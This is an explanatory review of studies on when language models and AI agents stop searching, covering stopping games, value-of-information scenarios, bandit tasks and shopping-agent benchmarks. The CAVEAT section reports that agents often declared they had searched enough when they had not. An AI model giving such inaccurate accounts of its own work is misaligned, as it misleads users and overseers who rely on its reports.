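If fusions work 80% of the time and triple the value, g is 1.6, and the player should keep fusing until one step is left. If they work 20% of the time and raise the value by only half, g is 0.1. The player would then need at least 11 steps to justify a fusion, so a player with ten steps should never fuse.

Zhang and Zhao, in *The Art of Knowing When to Stop* (2024), gave the same game to language models, which played seven rounds of each version. The last four columns below show the number of fusions before the switch to extraction, with the most common number for people and models:

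| Chance that a fusion works | Value of new crystal | Best policy | People | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | × 3 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | × 1.5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 20% | × 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 20% | × 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

GPT-4 Turbo under-searched in three versions and over-searched in one, yet its behaviour hardly changed. It switched about halfway through whatever the odds were. People's most common choices followed the odds better, although only 32% of them found the best switch point in the first version and 18% in the last. (GPT-3.5, the oldest model, often went back and forth between fusing and extracting, so it had no single switch point.)

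The effect of switching at the wrong time also depends on the version. By the formula above, a player who switches after five fusions earns about 81% of the best expected score in the last version but only 11% in the first.

Zhang and Zhao then added the formula and an example of optimal play to the prompt. This helped less than adding an explanation of why each move in the example was right, which brought the models much closer to the best switch points. But a model could have copied the switch point from the example without working out what another fusion was worth. The models also tended to start near the optimum and drift away from it in later rounds, while people moved towards it.

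### Twenty values, one choice

The secretary problem is a purer test of stopping, because the player only accepts or rejects each option, and rejections are final. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026), a set of text games for studying how agents learn from experience, includes a version with 20 values between 0 and 1, shown one at a time. The model scores 1 for accepting the highest value. For any other value, it scores half the ratio of that value to the highest, so accepting a value 95% as high as the best scores 0.475. Stopping at random scores about 0.26 on average.

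Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, averaged 0.46 a game over series of ten games. Different stopping behaviours could produce this average. A model would score 0.46 if it always took a value 92% as high as the best, or if it found the best a quarter of the time and otherwise took values averaging 56% of the best.

The score also can't be compared with the success rates of the classical secretary rule, because the values didn't come in random order. Each series of ten games had a hidden pattern, and the prompt mentioned only that there might be one. In one pattern the values always fell, so the first was the best. In another the best value was always at position 2. With 20 candidates, the classical rule rejects the first seven, so it would never have picked the best value in either pattern. A model could score 1 every time by noticing where the best value had been in earlier games.

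Mittal and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that earn high scores more likely. Its average score rose to 0.71 after training on separate games and to 0.76 after training on whole series. But on a pattern not used in training, the two trained versions scored 0.44 and 0.43, about the same as the untrained model's 0.43. Training therefore seems to have taught the model where to stop in familiar patterns without improving its general ability to judge when to stop.

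Three larger models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash) often played each new game in a series as if the earlier ones had not happened. In one version of the secretary game, explicitly telling models the pattern lowered their scores. Mittal and colleagues list accepting too early as one of the mistakes that cause such drops.

### When is a test worth its fee?

Many agents must decide whether to check something before relying on it. A check, such as another look at a hotel room, takes time or other resources, and it is worthwhile only if the result can lead to a better decision.

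An invented example, using numbers from one scenario in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), shows how to calculate the value of a test. An agent has one job to hand over and a partner who has a 70% chance of being reliable. A reliable partner does the job correctly 90% of the time, and an unreliable one 30% of the time. A failed job loses the agent 12 points. The agent can instead give up 3.5 points to use a backup that never fails.

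If the agent skips the test, the partner's chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 72%. Handing over the job then loses an average of 12 × 0.28 = 3.36 points, slightly fewer than using the backup.

If the agent first gives the partner a trial job, the partner passes 72% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the partner is reliable rises to 87.5%, and handing over the real job costs 2.10 points on average. After a failure, the probability falls to 25%. Handing over the job would then cost 6.60, so the agent pays 3.50 for the backup. The average cost after the trial is

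0.72 × 2.10 + 0.28 × 3.50 = 2.49.

The trial saves 0.87 points and is worth buying at any fee below that.

Now suppose using the backup loses 7 points. The agent will hand over the job even if the partner fails the trial, since the average loss from doing so is 6.60, which is still less than 7. The average loss after the trial is then 0.72 × 2.10 + 0.28 × 6.60 = 3.36, the same as without it. The trial has no value here because it changes what the agent should believe about the partner but not what it should do.

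Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios of this kind, with three decisions in each, and calculated the best choices by working backwards from the last decision. In 74 of the scenarios, the model has two partners and can pay to test either one before work begins, knowing that it may be able to replace one of them later. Testing is the best first move in 42 of these, and skipping the test is best in the other 32.

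In one of the 32, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source. Skipping the test gives an expected total cost of 10.009. Testing lowers the expected later costs to 9.962, but the fee brings the total to 10.262, so the information is worth only 0.046. Six of the seven models bought the test, and only GPT-5.6 Sol skipped it.

The table shows the first decision in all 74 scenarios. Other errors include testing the wrong partner.

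| Model | Wasteful tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | Other errors | Correct (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 9 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 | 2 | 55 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 | 7 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 | 4 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 | 2 | 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 | 4 | 41 |

An agent that always bought the better of the two tests, regardless of the fee, would be right in 42 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did only slightly better, and the two Claude models did slightly worse.

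Of the 108 wasteful tests that the models bought, 61 were not close calls, because they could not have lowered later costs even if they had been free. All but one of the 108 tested the partner who was going to stay. Perhaps the models favoured these tests because information about a partner who stays doesn't go out of date. That is a good reason to prefer one test to the other, but not a reason to buy either. The waste was often small, though. In the archive scenario, the unnecessary test adds about 2.5% to the total cost.

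Claude Sonnet 5 explored too little when information came from the work itself, although other results suggest that it searches too much. In one scenario, an agent can follow one of two advisers' routes or reserve both. Reserving both has a lower immediate cost (1.837, compared with 1.860), but the agent learns only whether at least one route worked. If it follows one adviser, it learns whether that adviser was right and can use this in later rounds. Over all three rounds, following one adviser costs 8.681 and reserving both costs 9.282. The agent should therefore accept an extra 0.023 in immediate cost to reduce the total by 0.601, but Claude Sonnet 5 reserved both routes.

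Claude Sonnet 5 took the immediate saving in 14 of 15 similar scenarios, even though this made its later decisions worse. Seven of the 15 have a counterpart in which the model can buy an explicit audit that provides the same kind of information. It chose correctly in all seven when it could buy an audit but in none when it had to learn through ordinary work, so whether it sought information depended on whether the option looked like a check.

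Each model went through each scenario once, so these figures don't show how often a model would repeat a choice. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol made only ten mistakes in 972 decisions across all 324 scenarios, which is very unlikely to be luck.

### Repeated choice with people for comparison

Other researchers look for early settling in bandit tasks, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward around an average the player doesn't know. The player can choose the arm that seems best so far (exploitation) or try a less familiar one to learn more about it (exploration). Regret is the total reward the player loses by not always choosing the best arm.

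In *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used two such tasks from psychology. In the simple one, two arms have fixed average rewards and the player makes ten choices. In the harder one, the average rewards of four arms drift over 300 choices, so an arm that was poor at the start may become the best. They had data from 45 people for the simple task and 31 for the harder one, and tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

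To describe how people and models explored, Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula in which the probability of choosing arm k is proportional to

exp(β(Qₖ + φSₖ + ρRₖ)).

Here Qₖ is the player's estimate of the arm's average, Sₖ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and Rₖ is 1 if the player chose the same arm last time and 0 otherwise. A low β means more random choices. A positive φ adds a bonus for uncertainty, which means directed exploration. A positive ρ means the player tends to repeat the last choice.

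Suppose one arm has an estimate of 50 with an uncertainty of 2, and another has an estimate of 48 with an uncertainty of 10. With a φ of 0.3 and no tendency to repeat, the totals in the brackets are 50.6 and 51, and the player leans towards the less familiar arm. With a φ of −0.3, the totals are 49.4 and 45, and the player avoids that arm.

In the simple task, people and models had similar regret, differing by roughly one wrong choice. But without explicit reasoning, the models showed less directed exploration than people. Directed exploration rose when Zhang and colleagues asked the models to think aloud before choosing, or used models trained to reason. Gemini came close to the human level, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded it.

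People and models differed more clearly on the harder task, where people had the lowest regret. Reasoning reduced the models' regret considerably and brought some of them close to the human level, but φ remained negative for every model. When averages drift, avoiding uncertain arms increases regret, because an arm that the player hasn't tried for a while is more uncertain and more likely to have changed. The models tended to commit to an arm early, with exploitation peaking around the 50th choice, whereas people exploited at a steadier rate throughout.

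The estimates of φ depend on an assumption about how players learn. Zhang and colleagues calculated Q and S with the same statistical procedure for every player. If a model misread its history of payoffs, its estimates would have differed from the calculated ones, and φ might reflect the misreading as well as any tendency to avoid uncertainty. Regret doesn't depend on this assumption, so the finding that people did better in the harder task is more reliable than the explanation for it.

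### Fifty rounds with the same colleague

The most extreme case of early settling comes from a delegation experiment. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), Choi, Li et al. asked a model to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two simulated colleagues over 50 rounds. Colleague A answered 60% of them correctly and B 50%, but the model didn't know this. Before each round, it saw how often it had asked each colleague and how often each had been right. The prompt also included a warning that a colleague with few attempts might be "underexplored".

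Choi and colleagues ran the experiment 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The runs clustered at two extremes, with the model choosing A either almost every time or almost never. GPT-5, the newest of the three, explored somewhat more than the other two when the researchers varied A's success rate, but it still often ended up at one extreme.

A simple rule could produce much the same pattern. Suppose an agent asks each colleague once and from then on always asks the one with the higher success rate. With a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, A gets its first question wrong and B gets its first one right. A's success rate is then 0%, and B's can never fall that low, so the agent asks B for the rest of the run. The reverse happens with a probability of 30%, so in half of all runs the first two questions determine which colleague the agent asks from then on.

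However, even a careful agent would sometimes choose the worse colleague, because after 25 questions each, B would still look at least as good as A about a quarter of the time. The loss is also modest, since an agent that always asks B can expect 25 correct answers instead of 30. Choi et al. compared the models with upper confidence bound (UCB), an algorithm that adds a bonus for colleagues with few attempts. UCB's choices leaned towards A without the models' clustering at both ends. But UCB is not the best possible policy for a game of only 50 rounds, so departing from it is not necessarily a mistake.

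Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour in another version is harder to defend. When A was right only 10% of the time and B still 50%, the model often gave A nearly all the questions. A is unlikely to have looked better for long in those runs, so the model may have been biased towards the name "Peer A" or the first line of the list. Researchers could test this by swapping the labels.

Repeated-choice tasks give only indirect evidence about a stopping rule, because a bandit player never has to stop exploring. It can return to a neglected arm at any time, so a researcher can see only that it hasn't explored for a while. The player also earns something from every choice and explores by giving up the payoff it could have earned elsewhere, whereas an agent looking for a hotel room earns nothing until it books one.

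An agent may choose A many times in a row for several reasons. It may have an aspiration level that A meets, it may think the two colleagues are too similar to be worth comparing, or it may just be repeating its last choice. Bandit tasks can show whether an agent tries uncertain options and whether it changes its mind when the evidence changes. They can't show the value at which it would stop searching, because no choice in these tasks ends the search.

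### Miscalculation or preference?

An agent can stop early because it miscalculates or because it prefers good-enough options, and it can stop late because it overestimates what information is worth. Researchers can distinguish miscalculation from preference by doing the calculation for the agent and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

Choi and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of their three models, in a version where A was right 60% of the time and B 40%. They counted a run as locked in if the model chose B in most of the last ten rounds. This happened in 50% of runs with the ordinary prompt, and in 23% when the prompt included the UCB formula and the model had to calculate the scores itself. When an outside calculator supplied the scores, no runs locked in, and the model's regret was almost the same as the algorithm's (9.9 and 9.8). The model had locked in because it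 lacked a method, and often failed to apply the formula when given one, rather than because it had a fixed tendency to settle. A model that can do the arithmetic might respond differently, but the researchers didn't repeat this comparison with GPT-4 or GPT-5.

The results for paid tests are harder to interpret. Gemini 3.8 Flash bought 26 wasteful tests and skipped no useful ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 bought 29 and skipped two. Random errors in valuing information should have made the models skip many useful tests too. Either a tendency to check or a systematic miscalculation could explain this pattern. A model will consistently buy too many tests if it values them by how much information they provide, without considering whether the results could change its decision. Claude Sonnet 5's failure to learn through ordinary work also counts against a general preference for gathering information.

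In another experiment, using 24 scenarios outside the set of 74, Chu and Huang told the models the exact probability that each partner was reliable, given what had happened so far. This corrected some mistakes and caused others. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved six decisions but got five wrong that it had previously got right. Knowing the probabilities isn't enough, because the model still has to work out what each action would cost later on. A more direct check would be to state in the prompt that a test costs 0.30 and will save 0.05 on average. If Gemini still bought the test when told to keep costs down, miscalculation could no longer be the reason.

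A model's tendencies are easier to see when the task has no correct answer. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions, each with a secret recipe, and tried to make it. The instructions did not require the player to learn more than one recipe. A surprise test at the end showed how many recipes the player knew.

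The 175 people in the comparison chose the same potion twice in a row 54% of the time and gradually learned several recipes. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B, each in 50 runs, repeated potions more often and preferred the easier ones. During the game, they brewed successfully more often than people did, but their scores dropped sharply in the surprise test because they had tended to stick with a recipe once it worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes.

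Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step made it more successful at brewing, but its choice of potions stayed largely the same. Because better reasoning didn't remove this pattern, it looks more like a tendency to settle than Qwen2.5-7B's lock-in does. It may still have come from how GPT-5 understood the task. A player who thinks each successful potion scores a point has no reason to try a new recipe, but would have no reason to repeat an old one if the aim were to learn.

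## How far do agents search when they shop or choose from long lists?

Shopping agents usually examine only a few of the available options, even when the user has asked for the best one. In one large simulated shop, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the wrong product 50 times out of 50 because it never looked past the first of 88 pages of results. Agents also buy what is at the top because models favour certain positions on a page, even when every option is already in view. This preference can look like early stopping.

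### Shops with one right answer

Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, built nine simulated marketplaces that sell products and services such as groceries, trainers, holiday lodging and freelance work. Each request combines hard requirements, such as a price limit, with preferences, such as the lightest weight and the longest battery life. Exactly one product meets every requirement and is the best on every preference. The agent therefore never has to trade weight against battery life, and the researchers can be certain whether it found the best product.

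Each shop has two versions with the same products and prices. One is a plain control, and the other uses eight common sales techniques, including sponsored slots, rankings that favour certain products, prices that leave out part of the cost until later, and low-stock warnings. The second version promotes a random set of products that never includes the best one. Everything on the pages is true, and the agent can still reach every product.

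Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6, attempted 52 shopping tasks three times in each of two versions, a control and one where the shop used its sales techniques. Each task had about 70 products. The models bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the control and 17.3% of the time with the sales techniques, while purchases of the promoted products rose from 1.3% to 62.8%. The agents could usually solve the tasks in the control, so most of the failures in the other version must come from how the shop presented the products.

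The wrong purchases fell well short of the right ones. Li and colleagues also scored each purchase from 0 to 1. A product that breaks a requirement scores 0. For any other product, they square the share of the possible improvement it achieves on each preference, then average the squares. Wrong purchases in the shops with sales techniques averaged about 0.11, the same score as a product that met the requirements but achieved only a third of the possible improvement on every preference.

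The techniques that determine what an agent sees first reduced agents' success the most. In the general store, GPT-5.6 Sol on its low reasoning setting bought the best product every time in the control. Its success rate fell to 63% when the shop used only sponsored slots and to 75% with only biased rankings. With only popularity and low-stock messages, the success rate was 98%.

### Page 1 of 88

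A harder version of the general store has 2,112 products for each of five tasks, spread over 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol, now on its high reasoning setting, attempted each task ten times. It bought the best product in 90% of the control runs. In all 50 runs with sales techniques, it stopped on page 1 and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best.

Something about the promoted page made GPT-5.6 Sol stop, since the request and the products were the same in both versions. Perhaps the badges and discounts made ordinary products look good enough. The step limit doesn't explain the stopping, because the agent could take up to 250 steps and no run in any of the experiments reached that limit. A fixed habit of reading one page doesn't explain it either. The best product is never on the first page in the shop's default order, so in the successful control runs the agent must have turned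 pages, filtered the list or sorted it.

Li and colleagues call this premature search closure. They also read 200 transcripts from the smaller shops and found that agents often declared they had searched enough, in both successful and failed runs. An agent's statement that its search is complete is therefore poor evidence that it is.

### When is the first page enough?

Stopping after one page can be sensible. Suppose all 2,112 products meet the user's requirements and the shop lists them in random order. A page of 24 has only about a 1% chance of including the very best product. But on average, the best of k randomly chosen products is better than a share k/(k + 1) of the whole catalogue:

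| Products examined | Average share of the catalogue that the best one beats |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83% |
| 24 (one page) | 96% |
| 48 (two pages) | 98% |

The second page adds two percentage points, so a user who only wants a good product has little reason to accept the extra time and computing cost. The agent needs to look at more products when few meet the requirements. If one product in six is suitable, a page of 24 contains about four candidates, and the best of those four beats 80% of the suitable products on average.

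This reasoning fails when the seller decides the order. If the shop fills its first pages with products from the worse half of the catalogue, the best of the first 24 will beat only about 48% of the products, and a second page will raise this to 49%. After two pages of mediocre laptops, the agent could also reasonably, but wrongly, infer that all the laptops are mediocre and that further search is pointless. If the seller puts good products first, a short search works even better than with a random order.

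The first page in *CAVEAT* can't contain the best product, but the promoted products were chosen without regard to quality, so the page isn't filled with especially bad ones. Stopping there might be acceptable for a user who wanted any decent laptop. These users asked for the best and set no limit on the search, and the shop had working filters and sorting, so stopping on page 1 was under-search.

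### Can the agents search further?

GPT-5.6 Sol could search the large shop when its tools encouraged it to. Li and colleagues had it write down the user's requirements and preferences before browsing, and gave it a verification tool to call before buying. To pass the check, the agent had to quote the total number of options or the full list of page numbers from the screen, and deal with any missing facts that could change the choice.

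With both the verification tool and the written requirements, the agent bought the best product in 80% of runs (12 of 15) in the large shop with sales techniques. It did so in 67% of runs with the tool alone and 7% with the written requirements alone. Having the tool available sometimes made the agent search more widely before calling it.

Instructions alone did much less. In another condition, the prompt contained similar advice, including "Do not commit merely because the first acceptable option appears", but the agent had no verification tool. It succeeded in 13% of runs (2 of 15). Across the experiments, this advice nearly doubled the number of steps agents took, so longer activity doesn't guarantee a better search. (How far prompts can change stopping behaviour in general is a separate question.)

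These results make it unlikely that GPT-5.6 Sol failed because it was unable to carry out the search. The weaker Qwen3.5-27B, however, reached only 4% in the ordinary general store with the same additions, so it may have been unable to search even when its tools called for it.

### The first offer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which an agent has to talk to sellers, whereas in most shops it can compare listings on its own. An assistant agent acts for a customer who wants, for example, particular Mexican dishes at a restaurant with outdoor seating. It searches for businesses, messages them and receives proposals from their agents. It ends the search by paying for one of the proposals.

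The assistant's instructions are to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price. The customer's gain from a purchase is

V × F − P,

where P is the price paid, F is 1 if everything fits and 0 if anything is missing, and V is twice the usual price of the items. If a meal usually costs $20, V is $40. Paying $18 for the right meal gives a gain of $22. Paying $18 at a restaurant without the required seating gives a loss of $18. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers.

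The models, which date from 2025 or earlier, did worse when they had more choice. In the restaurant market, with 100 customers and 300 businesses, Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. Welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figure says little about what it could do at its best.)

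Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many results they received. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception and messaged all of them. Its wider search didn't lead to better outcomes, so searching too little can't fully explain the fall in welfare.

The order in which proposals arrived had a much stronger effect. Every model favoured the first proposal, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and in many cases almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The preference was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the market for building contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

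An agent loses nothing by taking the first proposal if the later ones are no better, but it can lose money if it contacts unsuitable businesses and pays without checking. Suppose an agent messages three restaurants, all charging $18 for the meal above, and pays whichever replies first. If two of the three suit the customer, the average gain is $8.67. If only one does, the average loss is $4.67. Bansal and colleagues suggest that something like this happened with long lists, where agents started more conversations with unsuitable businesses and so received more poor proposals early. They also suspect that the extra conversations made it harder for the models to keep track of useful information. The experiment doesn't separate these two hypotheses.

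A preference for early proposals is also different from a preference for the top of a list. When the researchers listed three identical businesses in varying order, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, favoured the last position, choosing the third business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

### Leaving with a product that doesn't fit

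On the open web, an agent also has to decide which shops to visit. *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 350 tasks based on the purchase histories and reviews of real Amazon customers. Each task includes a description of the customer and a checklist of about 20 items on things such as price, brand and style. The systems return links to products, and a language model judges how many checklist items each product satisfies.

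No system averaged more than 38% in any type of task. Kim and colleagues read the records of the web agents, which operate a browser, and found that they gave up early in two ways. Some stopped at a page listing several products without opening any of them, although their instructions asked for links to individual products. Others noticed that a product was over budget or couldn't be shipped to the customer, yet finished without trying another shop.

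The researchers don't report how often either failure occurred. They suggest that web agents do badly because they can't recover from a poor product page. But in tasks where all the links worked, the researchers find that web agents sometimes go back and look for something better, and that they generally satisfied more of the checklist than search assistants, which work from search results.

The overall scores can't show how much early stopping matters, because broken and irrelevant links also lowered them. Between 25% and 59% of results failed because of these links, depending on the system. An agent could search carefully, find a suitable product and still lose the points by giving the wrong link.

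### Eight products on one screen

An agent that buys the first product on a page may have stopped before looking at the others, or it may have looked at them all and favoured the first because of its position. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) removed the first possibility as far as they could in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. Their simulated shop, ACES, shows eight products in two rows of four. The model receives all the information it needs in a single screenshot, so it doesn't have to turn pages or open listings.

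The prompt tells the model to examine the whole screenshot, choose a good product for a typical person, and explain how each product compares. For each of eight product types, such as toothpaste and washing machines, the researchers created 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products' positions and randomly varying their prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". Position was therefore unrelated to quality, so any systematic preference for a position had to come from the model.

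They estimated these preferences with a conditional logit model, which gives each product j on page i a score:

Uᵢⱼ = position + labels + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product j's own appeal.

The probability of choosing a product is then exp(Uᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all eight products. The model estimates how much each feature contributes while holding the others constant. For Claude Sonnet 4, a top-row position added 1.224 to the score, which multiplies the odds of choosing a product by exp(1.224), or 3.4, compared with the same product in the row below.

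The estimates imply the following choices among eight identical products. Without any position preference, every figure would be 12.5%.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3.4% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
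| Bottom row, column 2 | 7.9% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 6.9% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 4.5% | 4.3% | 12.1% |

Only GPT-4.1's choices resemble those of a shopper who starts at the top left and soon stops. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle of the top row and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third column, which stopping early while reading from left to right can't easily explain. Position effects also appeared when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, so the effects don't depend on how the models process images.

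The agents' position preferences are strong enough to cost a user money. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset a price increase of 113%. The figure was 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Telling a model to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues then added an instruction: "Do not be influenced by the position of the product." It made no statistically significant difference to the position preferences of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded somewhat:

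| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore position |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of top row on score | 0.659 | 0.420 |
| Effect of column 1, relative to column 4 | −0.247 | −0.058 |
| Effect of column 2, relative to column 4 | −0.701 | −0.361 |
| Effect of column 3, relative to column 4 | 0.092 | 0.297 |
| Chance of choosing an identical product in the most favoured position | 21% | 20% |
| Chance of choosing it in the least favoured position | 5% | 7% |

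The last two rows of the table follow from the estimates above them. The instruction weakened the preference for the top row but strengthened the preference for column 3, so the most favoured position kept nearly all of its advantage.

Gemini's preference for the top row was also less stable than the other models'. The estimate was 0.344 in the main experiment and 0.659 under the ordinary prompt here. The researchers had repeated the experiment in late September 2025 and found that the preference had grown since early August, although the model's name hadn't changed. The difference between the two estimates is larger than the effect of the instruction.

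Under a third prompt, with instructions to ignore position and prioritize price, all three models became much more sensitive to price, but some position effects remained. The models evidently could follow the instruction about price, so a general failure to follow the prompt doesn't explain the remaining position effects.

### Sponsored labels and sponsored slots

ACES also helps explain why sponsored slots did so much damage in *CAVEAT*. With position held constant, a "Sponsored" label made all three ACES models slightly less likely to choose a product, reducing a 10% chance of selection to between 7.9% and 8.9%. If the newer models react the same way, sponsored products sell because of their position, despite the label.

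Li and colleagues moved one inferior product from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top. Agents opened the product in 45 of 60 runs when it was in its normal place, but never bought it. When it was in the sponsored slot, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The researchers conclude that prominence changes how agents treat a product after seeing it.

That explanation is plausible, given the position preferences in ACES, but early stopping could produce the same result. An agent that opens the inferior product first, finds it acceptable and stops searching will buy it, even if it would have rejected the same product after seeing better ones. Its opinion of the product need not change. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the agents that bought the inferior product had also opened the best one.

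### Mistakes with everything in view

An agent can miss the best option even when it doesn't have to search and the options are placed at random. In simpler ACES tests, the eight products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. The table shows how often each model failed to choose that product.

| Difference | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
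|---|---|---|---|
| One product 1% cheaper | 0.5% | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| One product 10% cheaper | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| One product rated 0.1 higher | 28.7% | 15.1% | 0% |

Allouah and colleagues read the explanations that models gave for their wrong choices. Sometimes a model described all the products as identical, so it had apparently missed the difference. Sometimes it identified the better product but chose another without giving a reason. Other times it dismissed the difference as insignificant or a pricing error. These explanations may not reflect how the model chose, but they suggest that failing to find a fact and failing to use it are separate problems.

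A researcher could check for the first problem by asking the model to copy out every price and rating before it chooses. If the copy is correct and the choice is still wrong, the model had the information but didn't use it properly. This check matters more as the list grows, because the model has more facts to find and more comparisons to make. ACES always shows eight products, so it can't measure the effect of list length. The restaurant market used longer lists, but the agent also had to decide whom to contact.

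If an agent struggles with long comparisons, it could split a hundred listings into ten groups, choose the best of each group and then compare the ten winners. The best product overall is also the best in its own group, so it should reach the final comparison. This method wouldn't remove position preferences within each group, so it would be sensible to shuffle the products between repeated comparisons.

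### Which of these agents satisficed?

Most of these agents were asked for the best option, or the cheapest one that met every requirement, so satisficing would mean replacing the user's goal with an easier one. Buying a mediocre product early isn't enough to show that an agent did this.

The agents that took the first proposal in the restaurant market come closest to satisficing, and Bansal and colleagues describe them that way. But a satisficer must be willing to reject an offer that falls short. If an agent pays whoever replies first, it has no aspiration level, only a preference for speed or for the first thing it reads. Researchers could test this by leaving a required dish out of the first proposal and checking whether the agent waits for the next one, as a satisficer would.

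GPT-5.6 Sol bought an acceptable product from page 1 of the large shop, which is consistent with satisficing, but another experiment suggests a more complicated pattern. Li and colleagues gave it requests with two equally important preferences and varied which came first in the sentence. It never looked beyond the first three pages. In 45 of 50 runs, it bought whichever of the products it had inspected was best on the first preference mentioned. When they reversed the order, it did the same with the other preference in 41 of 50 runs.

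GPT-5.6 Sol bought a lighter laptop when the request mentioned weight first and a longer-lasting one when it mentioned battery life first. An agent that took the first acceptable laptop would have no reason to do this. Sol seems to have gathered a small set of products and then picked the best of them, judging by only one of the user's two preferences. In Cheek and Schwartz's terms, it had something like the goal of maximising (getting the best option) without the strategy (searching widely for it).

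The web agents that noticed a product was over budget but stopped anyway also weren't satisficing, because the product failed the standard they had just applied. The position preferences in ACES don't count as satisficing either, because those models were shown every product and asked only for a good one.

Researchers could test whether GPT-5.6 Sol has an aspiration level by changing the large shop. If they removed every acceptable product from page 1, a satisficer would go on to later pages until it found one. They could then make the first acceptable product slightly worse than the next one on the same page. A satisficer would buy the first, while an agent that compares a small set would buy the second.

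## When do agents stop gathering evidence?

Agents often keep gathering evidence after their own assessment of it gives them reason to stop. In the most detailed experiment so far, most agents kept querying a broken search tool after judging five results in a row useless. But in other experiments, agents answered before they had found what they needed.

A shopping agent has to look at something before it can buy, but an agent that answers questions may already have enough support for an answer, because a language model learns many facts in training. The right decision may then be to answer at once. If a question has no answer, the agent should abstain, which means telling the user that the answer is unknown or asking what they meant.

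Searching further can also do more harm to an agent than to a shopper. A shopper who can return to an earlier hotel loses only the time and effort of the extra search. But a document that an agent retrieves stays in the text from which the model writes its answer, so a misleading document can cause a wrong answer where the model would otherwise have been right.

### Questions without answers

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a set of 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Others rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential, such as whether a question about the capital of Georgia refers to the country or the US state. The researchers matched the unanswerable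 questions with answerable ones of similar length and subject.

Nine models from 2025 or earlier answered the questions with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstentions on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, which is a small change given that a language model did the scoring and a human grader agreed with only 84 of 100 of its abstention judgements.

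To measure what search costs, Xie and colleagues count tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The cost of a question is

tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches,

with weights based on typical prices. Dividing the total cost by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions, gives the tokens per correct answer. For example, a model that writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches once spends 1,200 on a question. If it is right 60% of the time, it spends 2,000 per correct answer. Across the nine models, search doubled the average from 382 to 765.

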